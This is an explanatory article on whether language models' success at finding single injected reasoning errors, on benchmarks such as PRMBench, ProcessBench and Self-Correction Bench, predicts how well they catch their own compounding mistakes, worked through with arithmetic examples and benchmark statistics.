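# Error detection in language-model reasoning: single injected errors and compounding mistakes

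## The question and the terms it needs

Error detection in language-model reasoning is the task of deciding whether a model's worked answer contains a mistake and, usually, which step the mistake is in. On harder questions, a language model normally writes out intermediate steps before answering. This sequence of steps is the reasoning chain, which papers also call a chain of thought or trace. Users read these chains to decide whether to trust an answer, and developers read them to find where a program went wrong. A model that could detect its own mistakes could also correct them before anyone saw the result.

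Researchers have built many benchmarks for this task since about 2023. Many of them insert a single deliberate mistake into a correct chain of reasoning and test whether a model finds it. In ordinary use, however, a model has to deal with its own mistakes. There are often several, and one may lead to another, hide it or undo it. The question is whether a model's score at finding a single inserted mistake predicts how well it copes with its own compounding mistakes.

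### A tank with two mistakes

A small arithmetic problem is enough to show most of the distinctions. A tank holds 240 litres. It loses 25% of its water, then gains 30 litres, and 6 households share what is left equally. The correct chain has three steps:

1. 25% of 240 is 60, and 240 − 60 = 180.
2. 180 + 30 = 210.
3. 210 ÷ 6 = 35.

Now take two possible mistakes. Error A puts 25% of 240 at 50. Error B adds 20 litres instead of 30.

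| Errors in the chain | After the loss | After the refill | Each share |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 180 | 210 | 35 |
| A | 190 | 220 | 36.7 |
| B | 180 | 200 | 33.3 |
| A and B | 190 | 210 | 35 |

Error A leaves ten litres too many in the tank and error B puts ten too few back, so the chain with both errors ends on the correct answer. Repairing only one of them makes the answer wrong. A grader who looks only at the final number therefore passes the worst chain in the table, which has both errors, and fails the two that have only one.

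Faulty chains also reach right answers in real data. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected chains from Google's PaLM 2 model and labelled the answer and the reasoning separately. Of their 300 chains on logical-deduction puzzles, 255 had a wrong answer but 294 contained a mistake, so at least 39 of the 45 chains with a right answer had a faulty step. Some of these mistakes may have had no effect on the answer, rather than cancelling each other as A and B do.

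### Names for errors and for what one does with them

An injected error is a mistake deliberately added to a correct chain by a rule, by hand or with another model. Papers also call such errors synthetic or inserted. For example, changing a 30 to a 20 injects B. *PRMBench* (2025), a benchmark of step-level mistakes, instructed a model to inject errors in ways such as modifying a chain so that one step contradicts another. A natural error is a mistake a model makes without being asked to.

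An own error is a natural error made by the same model that has to judge it. It is also called an on-policy error, as in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025). If a model writes 50 for 25% of 240, the error is natural whichever model checks the chain, but it is an own error only if the same model checks it. Tyen and colleagues warned that asking PaLM 2 to find mistakes in its own chains would probably give biased results, and they left the comparison to later work.

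Errors also differ in how they relate to earlier steps. With A alone, step 2 reads 190 + 30 = 220. The addition and the 30 are both correct, but the tank does not hold 220 litres. Step 2 is a carried-forward error, a step that follows validly from earlier steps but is false because one of them was false. Step 1 is the root error, which is wrong even if we accept everything before it. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) calls carried-forward errors "accumulation" errors and root errors "native" errors. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) gives a factual example, in which a model dates the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope to 1992 instead of 1990 and then correctly sets out to compute 2025 − 1992.

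The boundary is harder to draw when a chain contains both A and B. Step 2 then reads 190 + 20 = 210. Although 210 is the true figure, the step is a root error because the problem gives 30, not 20, whatever the tank held before. Step 3, 210 ÷ 6 = 35, is valid and true. It still counts as an accumulation error under the definition that Mukherjee and colleagues use, since one of its premises is a faulty step, but it is not an error under the definition above, because nothing in it is false. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) uses separate labels for correct and wrong conclusions from false premises, which is one way to distinguish such cases.

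Checking a chain involves several tasks. Detection is saying that the chain contains an error, localisation is saying which step it is in, and correction is repairing it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, scored all three separately and added a fourth, naming the type of error. A model can do well on one task and badly on another. For example, a checker who says "the share looks too big" has detected A without locating it, and one who solves the problem from scratch may get 35 without noticing the 50.

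Two kinds of checker recur in the literature. A process reward model is trained to score each step of a chain as right or wrong. A critic is a general language model prompted to judge the steps.

### Why researchers inject errors

The main advantage of injecting errors is that their locations are known and not open to dispute, whereas someone has to find a natural error before it can be labeled. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for failures of agents (language models that act through tools over many steps), uses the injection site as its answer key, on the grounds that this label is correct by construction and doesn't depend on any detector.

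Finding errors by hand is expensive. Tyen and colleagues had at least three people read every chain in four of their five tasks, and they call human annotation "a limited and expensive resource". The reading takes even longer for agents, and Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, describe tracing a failure to a step as labour-intensive. Li and colleagues instead had GPT-4 rewrite correct solutions into 1,800 flawed ones, with 100 for each of nine error types in each of two problem collections.

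Injecting errors also lets researchers control where they occur. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked which of six ways of laying out a chain helps people spot mistakes. They needed flawed chains with known error locations in each layout, which natural errors would not provide, so they made 42 and verified by hand that each contained exactly one intended error. In agent runs, researchers can also control what causes a failure. *Who&When Pro* replays a successful run exactly up to some point and injects a failure there. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps only the injections that turn success into failure, so nobody has to infer afterwards whether the mistake mattered.

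These advantages hold only if the injection does what its designer intended. When Li and colleagues had three people check 180 of their cases, 92.5% met the specification exactly. Injection can also leave detectable artefacts, so *CatchBench* includes a check that a detector relying only on them does not easily score well.

The practice of injecting one error at a time is older than language models. The *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* from ISTQB, the international body that certifies software testers, defines fault injection as intentionally adding defects to a system to find out whether it can detect them and possibly recover. In the release notes, a reviewer asks for wording that says the method adds one defect at a time.

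### Four differences between the test and use

The usual test departs from use in four ways, and researchers can vary each of them separately.

1. Origin: the error in the test is injected. Somebody chose it, often from a list of types, whereas a model's own errors come from whatever that model finds hard. A model that never slips on percentages may instead read "loses 25%" as "25% remains", which was not on the list.
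2. Authorship: the error stands in text presented as someone else's, usually pasted into the prompt. In use it stands in text the model has just written. The faulty step may be the same word for word.
3. Number: the error is alone. Agent runs seldom look like that. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 81.1% of 143 runs in TRAIL, a collection of annotated agent runs, carry more than one marked error, with an average of about four.
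4. Dependence: the error is independent of any other. Having several errors does not by itself change this. If the tank problem had a separate part about the colour of the lid, a slip there would leave A exactly as it was.

A benchmark can remove one of these differences and leave the others. The PaLM 2 chains contain natural errors, but for the other models that Tyen and colleagues tested, the chains are text that another model wrote, and the labels mark only the first mistake. If all four things change at once and scores fall, we can't tell which change caused the drop.

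For practical reasons, early benchmarks did not cover the number of errors in a solution or the dependence of one error on another. Li and colleagues restricted themselves to one error in one step "to simplify the evaluation process" and left harder cases to future work. Tyen and colleagues told annotators to stop at the first wrong step, because a later step might be a logically correct deduction from the earlier mistake. Mukherjee and colleagues complain that previous work handled such steps only by discarding everything after the first error. Stopping early makes labels cleaner, but it also removes most of the data needed to study several errors at once.

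### How errors interact

Two errors interact when the effect of one on the outcome, on later errors or on detection depends on whether the other is present. Adding one more mistake to the tank example helps show all the main kinds of interaction. Error C adds 40 litres instead of 30. Like A, it leaves ten litres too many, so C alone gives shares of 36.7 litres, and A and C together give 38.3. Suppose also that the question is only whether each household's share fits into its can. The true share is 35 litres, so the right answer is yes for cans of 36 or 37 litres.

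| Kind | What happens | In the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying forward | A later step is false only because an earlier one is | After A, the valid step 190 + 30 = 220 |
| Raising the rate of later errors | A mistake in the chain makes fresh mistakes more likely | After writing 50, the model misreads 30 as 20 more often than it otherwise would |
| Masking | One error prevents the detection of another | The checker stops at A and never reads B |
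| Cancellation | The errors undo each other's effect on the outcome | A and B together give 35 |
| Joint necessity | The failure needs both errors | A and C, with 37-litre cans |
| Overdetermination | Either error would suffice for the failure | A and C, with 36-litre cans |

Carrying an error forward is easy to confuse with a raised error rate. The 220 follows from the 190 by correct arithmetic, so correcting the 190 and recomputing removes it. A misread 30 is a new root error that remains after that correction. To explain how such errors accumulate, Wu and colleagues borrow the idea from robotics that a system trained only on good examples has little guidance on how to recover once errors have put it in an unfamiliar situation.

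Engineers encountered some of these patterns long ago. Electropedia, an international electrotechnical vocabulary, defines *fault masking* (2015) as a "condition in which one fault prevents the detection of another". For programs with several bugs, *Debugging the Undebuggable Why Multi Fault Programs Break Debugging and Repair Tools* (2025) distinguishes masking, synergy and cascading, and notes that combined faults can produce new failures.

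Attribution, which means naming the error or errors responsible for a failed outcome, is especially difficult when errors interact. In most attribution benchmarks, the target is the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Researchers can test a candidate step by replay, in which they restore the run to the state before that step, change the step, and let the model continue to see whether the outcome changes. *AgenTracer* builds labels for failed agent runs this way. Replay works well for A alone. If 50 is replaced with 60 and the chain continues correctly, the share comes out at 35.

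When A and C are both present and the cans hold 36 litres, correcting only A or only C still gives the wrong answer, so no single step is decisive. Benchmark designers can settle such cases by convention. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark of agents that carry out physical experiments, attributes the failure to the earlier cause that is sufficient on its own, which here is A. With 37-litre cans, correcting either one gives the right answer, and A is chosen only because of the word "earliest", although the failure needed C just as much. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) excludes failures with no single decisive mistake from its analysis of first mistakes.

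### What "predict" can mean

Suppose three hypothetical models find 90%, 80% and 70% of injected errors. In the strictest sense, these scores predict performance in use if each model finds about the same share of its own interacting errors. A company that plans to let a model run without a human check needs scores that are predictive in this sense, because it cares how many mistakes get through.

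If the rates in use are 60%, 50% and 40%, the measured rates are wrong but the models are still ranked correctly, so a buyer choosing among the three would still choose correctly. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) ask a similar question about attribution benchmarks, namely whether a comparison between two methods still holds when the mix of injected and natural failures changes.

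With the same invented figures, subtracting 30 points converts one score to the other. A conversion is useful only if it also holds for models that weren't used to work it out. If the right amount to subtract is 30 for one model and 5 for the next, someone still has to measure each new model in use, and the benchmark has saved no work.

Models are harder to compare as error checkers when each checks its own work, because each then reads different reasoning chains. On a benchmark with injected errors, they all read the same ones. A strong solver makes fewer mistakes, and those may be harder to see. It could therefore find a smaller share of its own mistakes than a weak solver finds of its more obvious ones, and still be the better checker. To separate checking ability from the difficulty of the errors, researchers would also have to let the models check each other's chains.

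## How benchmarks for a single reasoning error are built: PRMBench and ProcessBench

PRMBench and ProcessBench both test whether a checker can tell good steps from bad ones in a finished, step-by-step solution to a mathematics problem. A model deliberately inserted the mistakes in PRMBench, while those in ProcessBench occurred naturally. Researchers have run many of the same process reward models and critics on both, so comparing the results gives a first, rough test of whether checkers that are good at finding injected errors are also good at finding natural ones.

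PRMBench and ProcessBench grew out of smaller efforts. Tyen and colleagues published their labelled PaLM 2 chains in 2023 as BIG-Bench Mistake. MathCheck-GSM, from 2024, has 516 synthetic cases built on grade-school word problems. For PRM800K, people judged the individual steps of model-written solutions to competition problems. Newer collections have harder problems, solutions from more models, and thousands of cases, but they mostly still label natural errors only up to the first mistake.

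### PRMBench: rewriting correct solutions

Song, Su and colleagues built *PRMBench* from PRM800K solutions in which every step was correct. GPT-4o then rewrote these solutions to contain a chosen type of error. The eight types are redundant steps, circular reasoning, false statements, contradictions between steps, rules borrowed from a field where they don't apply, false statements made with great confidence, missing conditions, and subtly altered statements that still look right. A ninth category contains only correct solutions, as a control.

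One problem is to find x³ − 2x + 1, given that x² − x − 1 = 0. The correct solution replaces x² with x + 1 and gets 2. In the altered version, step 8 contradicts an earlier step by replacing x² with x − 1, so step 9 gives 0.

GPT-4o returned each altered solution with a list of the steps that were now wrong, and this list became the answer key. Song and colleagues filtered out badly formatted cases. The collection has 6,216 chains containing 83,456 labelled steps, and five volunteers read a tenth of it. They judged the alteration plausible and of the intended type in over 92% of cases. If that sample is representative, up to about 500 chains have a questionable alteration.

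PRMBench's main score, PRMScore, averages two F1 values, one for detecting wrong steps and one for detecting correct steps. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For wrong steps, precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that the checker flags. The published formula doesn't specify how the two F1 values are weighted, but the published scores match equal weights.

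In a hypothetical set of 100 steps, 16 are wrong, which is close to the proportion in PRMBench. A checker flags 12 steps, of which 8 are actually wrong.

- For wrong steps, precision is 8/12 and recall is 8/16, so F1 is 0.57.
- For correct steps, the checker passes 88, of which 80 are correct, out of 84 correct steps in total. F1 is 0.93.
- PRMScore is the average, 0.75, or 75 on the usual scale.

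A checker that marks every step correct gets 0 for wrong steps and 0.91 for correct ones, so it scores about 46 without finding any errors. Math-Shepherd, an early process reward model, scored only slightly higher, at 47.0. The best models that Song and colleagues tested, o1-mini and a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0, reached 68.8, and human volunteers reached 83.8 on a sample of 450 chains.

A model's score is a poor guide to how many mistakes it will miss, because models with similar scores can behave very differently. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model, scored 65.5, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, used as a critic, scored 66.0. The reward model caught 30.6% of the wrong steps, while the critic caught 57.2%. But the critic also flagged many more correct steps as wrong. It accepted 82.3% of the correct steps, compared with 95.4% for the reward model.

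### How many errors a PRMBench chain holds

The instructions allowed GPT-4o to "adjust one or more steps", and it often adjusted more than one. The average chain has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are marked as wrong. The average number marked as wrong ranges from 1.6 for contradictions to 2.8 for circular reasoning and for false statements. In a companion set on physics, chemistry and biology, more than a third of all steps are marked as wrong.

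Some of the extra labels in PRMBench fall on steps that follow from the altered one. Others mark the same kind of alteration in two places, such as two redundant checks of a sum. The extra labels therefore don't make PRMBench a benchmark of several independent errors. The labels don't distinguish these cases, and they are mixed in an example that Song and colleagues present as representative.

The problem asks for a product of four terms, each of the form 1 + cosine. The solution correctly rewrites it as a product of squared sines before the altered part begins. The answer key marks eight consecutive steps as wrong.

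| Step | What it contains | Judged by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Proposes the formula for a sum of sines, though the problem has a product | A poor choice of method |
| 9–11 | States that formula and applies it to the two angles | True |
| 12 | Evaluates the result but forgets to halve both angles | A new root error |
| 13 | Simplifies to √2 | A carried-forward error |
| 14 | Remarks that this does not help with the product | True |
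| 15 | Gives 1/8 as the answer | True, but without a derivation |

So this chain contains a misguided step, a new error within the detour, a consequence of that error and at least four true statements, all with the same label. In the accompanying explanation, only steps 8 to 13 are listed as faulty. The reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 judged steps 9, 11 and 14 correct, and all three are misses according to the answer key.

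The extra labels also affect scores. By the formula above, a checker that flags only the first wrong step in an average chain would get a PRMScore of about 80. It would lose the other 20 points entirely on later steps labeled wrong, some of which a careful reader might not consider wrong. A PRMBench chain is therefore better described as containing one alteration than one error.

### ProcessBench: collecting natural errors

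For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took grade-school problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote solutions. Because some models write many short paragraphs and others a few long ones, one of the twelve, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, redivided each solution into steps of similar size. The team then sampled equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers.

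Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics identified the first wrong step in each solution or reported that there was none. They could see a reference solution, because even they hesitated over problems they had not solved. Three annotators checked each solution, and up to two more were added if the first three disagreed. The team kept a solution only if three annotators gave the same answer, and discarded about 30% of the solutions under this rule. Of the rest, 2,221 contain an error and 1,179 do not.

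Annotators disagreed more often about faulty solutions than about correct ones. Among Omni-MATH solutions in the final set, the first three annotators agreed on 47.8% of the faulty ones and 80.1% of the correct ones. Zheng and colleagues note that the discarded solutions may include especially hard problems. The discarded set may also include solutions with interrelated errors, where people can reasonably disagree about which step went wrong first. Those would be the most useful cases for studying how errors interact.

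Like the annotators, the checker returns the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if it finds no error. The score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. Suppose a checker identifies the earliest wrong step in 60 of 100 faulty solutions and returns −1 for 90 of 100 correct ones. Its score is 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.72. A checker that detects a mistake but places it one step late gets no credit for that solution. A checker that passes everything scores 0 here but 46 on PRMBench, so the two benchmarks' scores are on different scales.

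In the original tests, o1-mini averaged 87.9 over the four collections, QwQ-32B-Preview 71.5 and GPT-4o 61.9. Almost every model scored lower on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K, and GPT-4o fell from 79.2 to 53.5. Math-Shepherd averaged 31.5, while a process reward model that the team trained on PRM800K's human labels averaged 56.5. Math-Shepherd was trained on automatic labels, which rate a step by how often a model reaches the right answer when it continues from that step. Zheng and colleagues criticize these labels because they depend heavily on which model continues the solution, and because a model can reach the right answer from a wrong step.

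That second problem is common. Of the 1,700 solutions with a correct final answer, 521 (31%) contain an error. The share is 3.5% in GSM8K and 51.8% in Omni-MATH.

### What the earliest-error rule leaves out

Zheng and colleagues stop labeling at the first mistake for much the same reason as Tyen and colleagues. It is debatable whether a step that follows validly from a wrong value is correct, and debatable labels make a benchmark hard to score.

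ProcessBench does not label the steps after the first error. Its OlympiadBench solutions with an error have about nine steps, and many of the first errors fall in the second to sixth, which leaves three to seven steps unlabeled. Those steps may contain valid consequences of the first error, new root errors, or a repair.

In the tank problem from the previous section, ProcessBench's rule puts the error in step 1 for the chain with both A and B. A checker gets full marks for finding A even if it never reads further, but nothing if it misses A and notices that 20 should have been 30. Neither score would change if B were absent, so this scoring cannot show whether A makes B harder to see.

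ProcessBench records at most one error per solution, so its labels also don't show whether those 521 solutions reached the right answer because a later error cancelled the first, because the first error was harmless, or because the model noticed the error and worked around it.

Other collections differ in how they treat steps that carry an earlier error forward. In the second phase of PRM800K's test set, solutions end at the first wrong step. PRMBench labels the whole solution, but GPT-4o could list a step as wrong only if it had also modified that step, and it had no rule for valid deductions from a false premise. Mukherjee and colleagues give such deductions a separate label. In *MedPRMBench*, a medical benchmark with injected errors, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the checker judge every step, on the grounds that clinical errors can spread and occur together.

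These choices affect how a checker is scored. Suppose that, on the chain with only error A, a checker flags step 2 because the tank does not hold 220 litres. That flag is correct under one convention and a false alarm under another. Under the earliest-error rule, whether it flags step 2 does not matter, provided it flagged step 1.

### Do the two benchmarks rank models alike?

Zheng, Wang and colleagues list nine math-trained process reward models and their scores on both benchmarks. Most of the scores come from the original papers, but the team produced the four marked with an asterisk.

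| Process reward model | PRMBench score | Rank | ProcessBench score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 1 | 73.1* | 1 |
| Pure-PRM-7B | 65.3 | 2 | 56.7* | 2 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 | 3 | 42.1 | 4 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 61.1 | 4 | 36.4 | 5 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 60.1 | 5 | 35.3* | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 58.3* | 6 | 56.5 | 3 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 54.4 | 7 | 28.4 | 8 |
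| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 54.2 | 8 | 26.6 | 9 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.0 | 9 | 31.5 | 7 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the two sets of ranks and equals 1 when the orders are identical. The squared differences in rank add up to 18, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 18 / (9 × 80) = 0.85. The same two models lead both lists and the same three come last. Four general models also have scores in both original papers: o1-mini, QwQ-32B-Preview, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Math-72B. Including them brings the total to thirteen models, and the correlation is still 0.85.

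This is evidence that the benchmarks measure something in common, but nine models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.4 to 0.97, and it assumes that the models are independent, which they are not. The two Skywork models share a developer, as do the two RLHFlow models, and several of the nine build on Qwen2.5-Math.

The correlation also depends on which models and problems are included. For the six of the nine models that ProcessBench's own paper covers, the correlation with PRMBench is 0.66 on all of ProcessBench and 0.77 on its MATH part alone. PRMBench's chains also come from MATH problems, so part of the disagreement may reflect problem difficulty rather than where the errors came from, but six models are too few to draw a firm conclusion from the difference between the two correlations.

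PRMBench and ProcessBench rank models in a similar order, but a score on one cannot be converted into a score on the other. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B are 0.4 points apart on PRMBench, which uses injected errors, and 31 points apart on ProcessBench. The medical team's own process reward model caught 53.1% of errors on ProcessBench and 24.7% on PRMBench.

Not all of this can be attributed to the origin of the errors, because the benchmarks also differ in difficulty, scoring formula, treatment of later steps and what they count as an error. For example, PRMBench penalises a checker for accepting a redundant but true step, while ProcessBench's guidelines don't mention redundancy. To isolate the effect of origin, someone would have to inject errors into solutions to ProcessBench's problems, label them by the same rule and compare the scores.

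Even then, the comparison would cover only one of the four differences between test and use. In both benchmarks, the checker reads text presented as someone else's, and neither benchmark has labels that separate several root errors in one chain. The correlation therefore supports only the claim that process reward models that do well on injected errors also tend to do well at finding the first natural error in other models' solutions. It is not evidence of how well they find their own errors or errors that interact.

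Song and colleagues ran a different check, closer to practical use. They had process reward models pick the best of eight answers to each problem and compared the models' success rates with their PRMScores. The rank correlation, measured by Somers' D, was −0.05 for seven models on two collections of competition problems and averaged 0.28 for thirteen models on four collections. The correlation is weak partly because the task barely separates the models. The seven models' average success rates all lay between 72.7% and 75.1%. Still, Math-Shepherd had the lowest PRMScore of the seven and the second-best success rate.

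Almost all these scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and critics have improved a great deal since. Researchers still use ProcessBench and its earliest-error rule to evaluate process reward models. Among the models compared in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM is still the strongest overall. The closest figures for recent critics come from medicine. Under the PRMBench formula, GPT-5.4 scored 75.4 on MedPRMBench and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 63.6. These scores can't be compared with o1-mini's 68.8 because the chains and error types are different.

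### Error types and prompts

A single score also averages over types of error, and models detect some types much better than others. PRMBench shows this most clearly because each altered chain has one intended type of error. The table gives PRMScores for a process reward model, a critic and the human volunteers.

| Type of error | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | GPT-4o | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 49.0 | 57.0 | 80.2 |
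| Missing condition | 57.6 | 62.5 | 81.6 |
| False statement | 71.8 | 72.0 | 84.8 |
| Confident false statement | 78.5 | 71.1 | 86.1 |

The reward model caught 3.5% of the redundant steps and 43.3% of the wrong steps in chains with false statements. The low score on redundancy is unsurprising, since the model was trained to judge correctness. Failing to catch a missing condition is more worrying, because the omission can make a solution invalid.

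Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, found a similar pattern outside mathematics. They took 400 scenarios, each with an image and a short text, and had a model explain step by step whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. They then made altered versions of clean explanations, each with one error: an omitted step, a contradiction or an invented detail. They tested whether six models that can read images, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, could detect the errors. The models detected 70–94% of contradictions, 50–88% of invented details and only 30–68% of omissions.

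People had the same difficulty. In a study with 800 participants, each of whom saw one explanation, readers flagged 69.0% of the contradictions, 66.3% of the inventions and 39.4% of the omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of the explanations that contained no error. To find an omission, the reader has to work out what should have been there, whereas a contradiction appears in the text. Some omitted steps may also have seemed too obvious to state, which Park and colleagues accept could have lowered the detection rate for omissions.

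The wording of the instructions mattered nearly as much as the type of error, but only for omissions. With a generic request to find errors, the checker caught 31% of omissions. With a prompt that described the three error types, it caught 79%, and false alarms on clean explanations stayed at 20%. With a prompt aimed at omissions, it caught 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. The paper is inconsistent about which of these prompts produced its main results, so the range of 30–68% is best read as the result of one setup. By comparison, GPT-4o's PRMScore stayed between 66.8 and 68.2 when Song and colleagues gave it zero, one or two worked examples.

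A published detection rate therefore measures a model's performance with a particular prompt. PRMBench explicitly asks critics to rate each step for redundancy as well as validity. A user who asks a model to "check this" gives no such instruction, and a model reviewing its own work may not have one either.

The mix of error types is just as important, because researchers choose it when they inject errors, and it may not match the mix in models' own mistakes. Park and colleagues also collected unaltered explanations from the same six models and had GPT-5.2 look for the three error types. It found omissions in roughly 56–68% of them, far more often than contradictions or inventions. Two people who reviewed a sample agreed with it 92% of the time, but GPT-5.2 was itself one of the models under test. The figures also describe moral judgements about images, so the proportions in mathematics could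 be quite different.

The mix of error types in a benchmark can change a checker's overall score. In a repeat test with 50 explanations per type, the checker caught 100% of the contradictions, 95.6% of the inventions and 28.4% of the omissions. With equal numbers of each, it would catch about 75% of all errors. If 60% of the errors were omissions and the rest were split evenly between the other two types, the same checker with the same prompt would catch about 56%.

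## The same error shown as the model's own and as a user's: Self-Correction Bench

In PRMBench and ProcessBench, the checker always reads a solution that appears to be someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) keeps the error the same but places it either in the user's message or in the model's own turn, and the model continues from there. Most of the models tested did not correct errors equally often in both places, so their scores on pasted text are not a fair guide to how well they check themselves.

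### One error in two places

Error A from the tank problem, which gives 25% of 240 as 50, can appear in two ways. In one version, the user's message contains the problem followed by the faulty solution, and the model replies. In the other, the user's message contains only the problem, and the model's turn opens with the faulty solution. Tsui leaves out the marker that would end that turn, so the model continues as if it had just written the mistake. Neither version includes a request to check anything. Another model judges whether the tested model reached the right answer.

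Tsui used three collections of errors:

- SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as 3 for 1 + 1.
- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 grade-school word problems. GPT-4.1 put one mistake into a correct solution and carried it through to a wrong answer.
- PRM800K-SC has 448 competition problems, with wrong solutions that a fine-tuned GPT-4 produced without being asked to.

Tsui calls all of these errors injected, because each is inserted into the turn of a model that did not write it. Under the definitions used so far, the errors in PRM800K-SC are natural, although not the tested model's own. One of these solutions counts the ways to seat five Democrats, five Republicans and an Independent around a table. It counts 60 orders for the Democrats instead of 120, makes the same mistake for the Republicans, and gets 7,200 instead of 28,800. So some of these chains contain more than one mistake,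 but the score depends only on the final answer.

The blind spot compares the two versions:

Blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's turn ÷ share corrected in the user's message)

Suppose a model corrects 60% of errors in the user's message and 21.3% of the same errors in its own turn. Its blind spot is 1 − 21.3/60 = 64.5%. A value of 0 means the model corrected errors at the same rate in both places, and a negative value means it did better in its own turn. Tsui also sets the blind spot to 0 if a model corrects nothing in the user's message.

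### The size of the blind spot

The blind spot averaged 64.5% over 14 open models that were not trained in long reasoning or ran with it switched off. The table gives the models' average success rates. Its last column applies the formula to those averages, so it only approximates Tsui's figure, which is the average of the models' individual blind spots.

| Collection | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's turn | Model's turn, plus "Wait" | Blind spot |
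|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% | 45% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% | 79% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% | 68% |

Individual models varied widely around the averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B with reasoning off corrected 0.4%.

Closed models have the blind spot too. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors when they appeared in the user's message, but 42.7% when they appeared in its own turn. Its blind spots on the three collections were 57%, 33% and 34%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's were 16%, 63% and 79%.

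Models trained to reason at length had small blind spots, and some had negative ones. The Qwen3 models allow an especially close comparison because the same weights, with the same stored knowledge, can run with reasoning on or off. Averaged over the three collections, Qwen3-32B corrected 4.5% of the errors in its own turn with reasoning off and 89.4% with it on. Reasoning also gives the model more computation, however, so the two modes differ in that respect too.

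Because the blind spot is a ratio, it is a poor measure of how many errors go uncorrected. Llama-3.1-8B has a blind spot of 89% on PRM800K-SC, but its rate drops only 16 points, from 18.1% to 2.0%. Claude Sonnet 4 has a smaller blind spot on the trivial questions, 57%, but drops 57 points.

### What narrows the gap

Adding the word "Wait" after the wrong text reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less than "Wait" on the two harder collections. Tsui concludes that the models can correct these errors but need something to trigger the correction. But every case in the benchmark contains an error, so the scores do not show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct step.

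Tsui's explanation is that models learn from human demonstrations, which rarely include a mistake that the writer then retracts, and that much synthetic training data imitates these demonstrations. By contrast, reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers lets a model keep any habit that leads to them, including retracting mistakes. Consistent with this explanation, the reasoning model QwQ-32B began with "Wait" 76.8% of the time when it continued from a wrong solution in PRM800K-SC.

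To test the explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that include errors and their corrections. The blind spot fell by 76.0%, even though over 98% of the traces were not about mathematics. On GSM8K-SC, the share of errors corrected rose from 1.9% to 36.3% in the model's own turn and fell from 65.2% to 55.6% in the user's message. The lower share in the user's message also reduces the measured blind spot, but most of the reduction came from more corrections in the model's own turn. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) also supports the explanation. Models trained to verify their own solutions became better at detecting and correcting errors while reasoning.

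Tsui also searched two small models for a pattern of activity that distinguishes text in the user's role from text in the model's. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activity towards the user side of that pattern raised its correction rate on GSM8K-SC from 1.9% to 31.4%, while a random shift of the same size barely changed the rate. The word "Wait" hardly moved the models along this pattern, so it probably works in another way. Models may have learned from ordinary text that such words usually come before a second look.

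### The models' own errors

None of these results involve mistakes the tested model made itself. Tsui therefore also tested three small models on their own faulty answers from ProcessBench and RewardBench 2, a benchmark for models that score answers. He presented each model's errors to it as external text, the condition in which the 14 models had done well. The table gives the share they corrected, with the number of errors in brackets.

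| Model | ProcessBench, all | ProcessBench, GSM8K and MATH only | RewardBench 2, facts | RewardBench 2, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 6.1% (198) | 10.5% (105) | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.4% (172) | 12.5% (64) | 5.3% (76) | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.9% (274) | 12.4% (105) | 10.8% (130) | 4.3% (138) |

Over the full sets, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of their own errors. Leaving out the two hardest parts of ProcessBench raises the rates slightly, but the remaining samples are small. For example, the 12.5% rate for Qwen2.5-7B means it corrected 8 of 64 errors.

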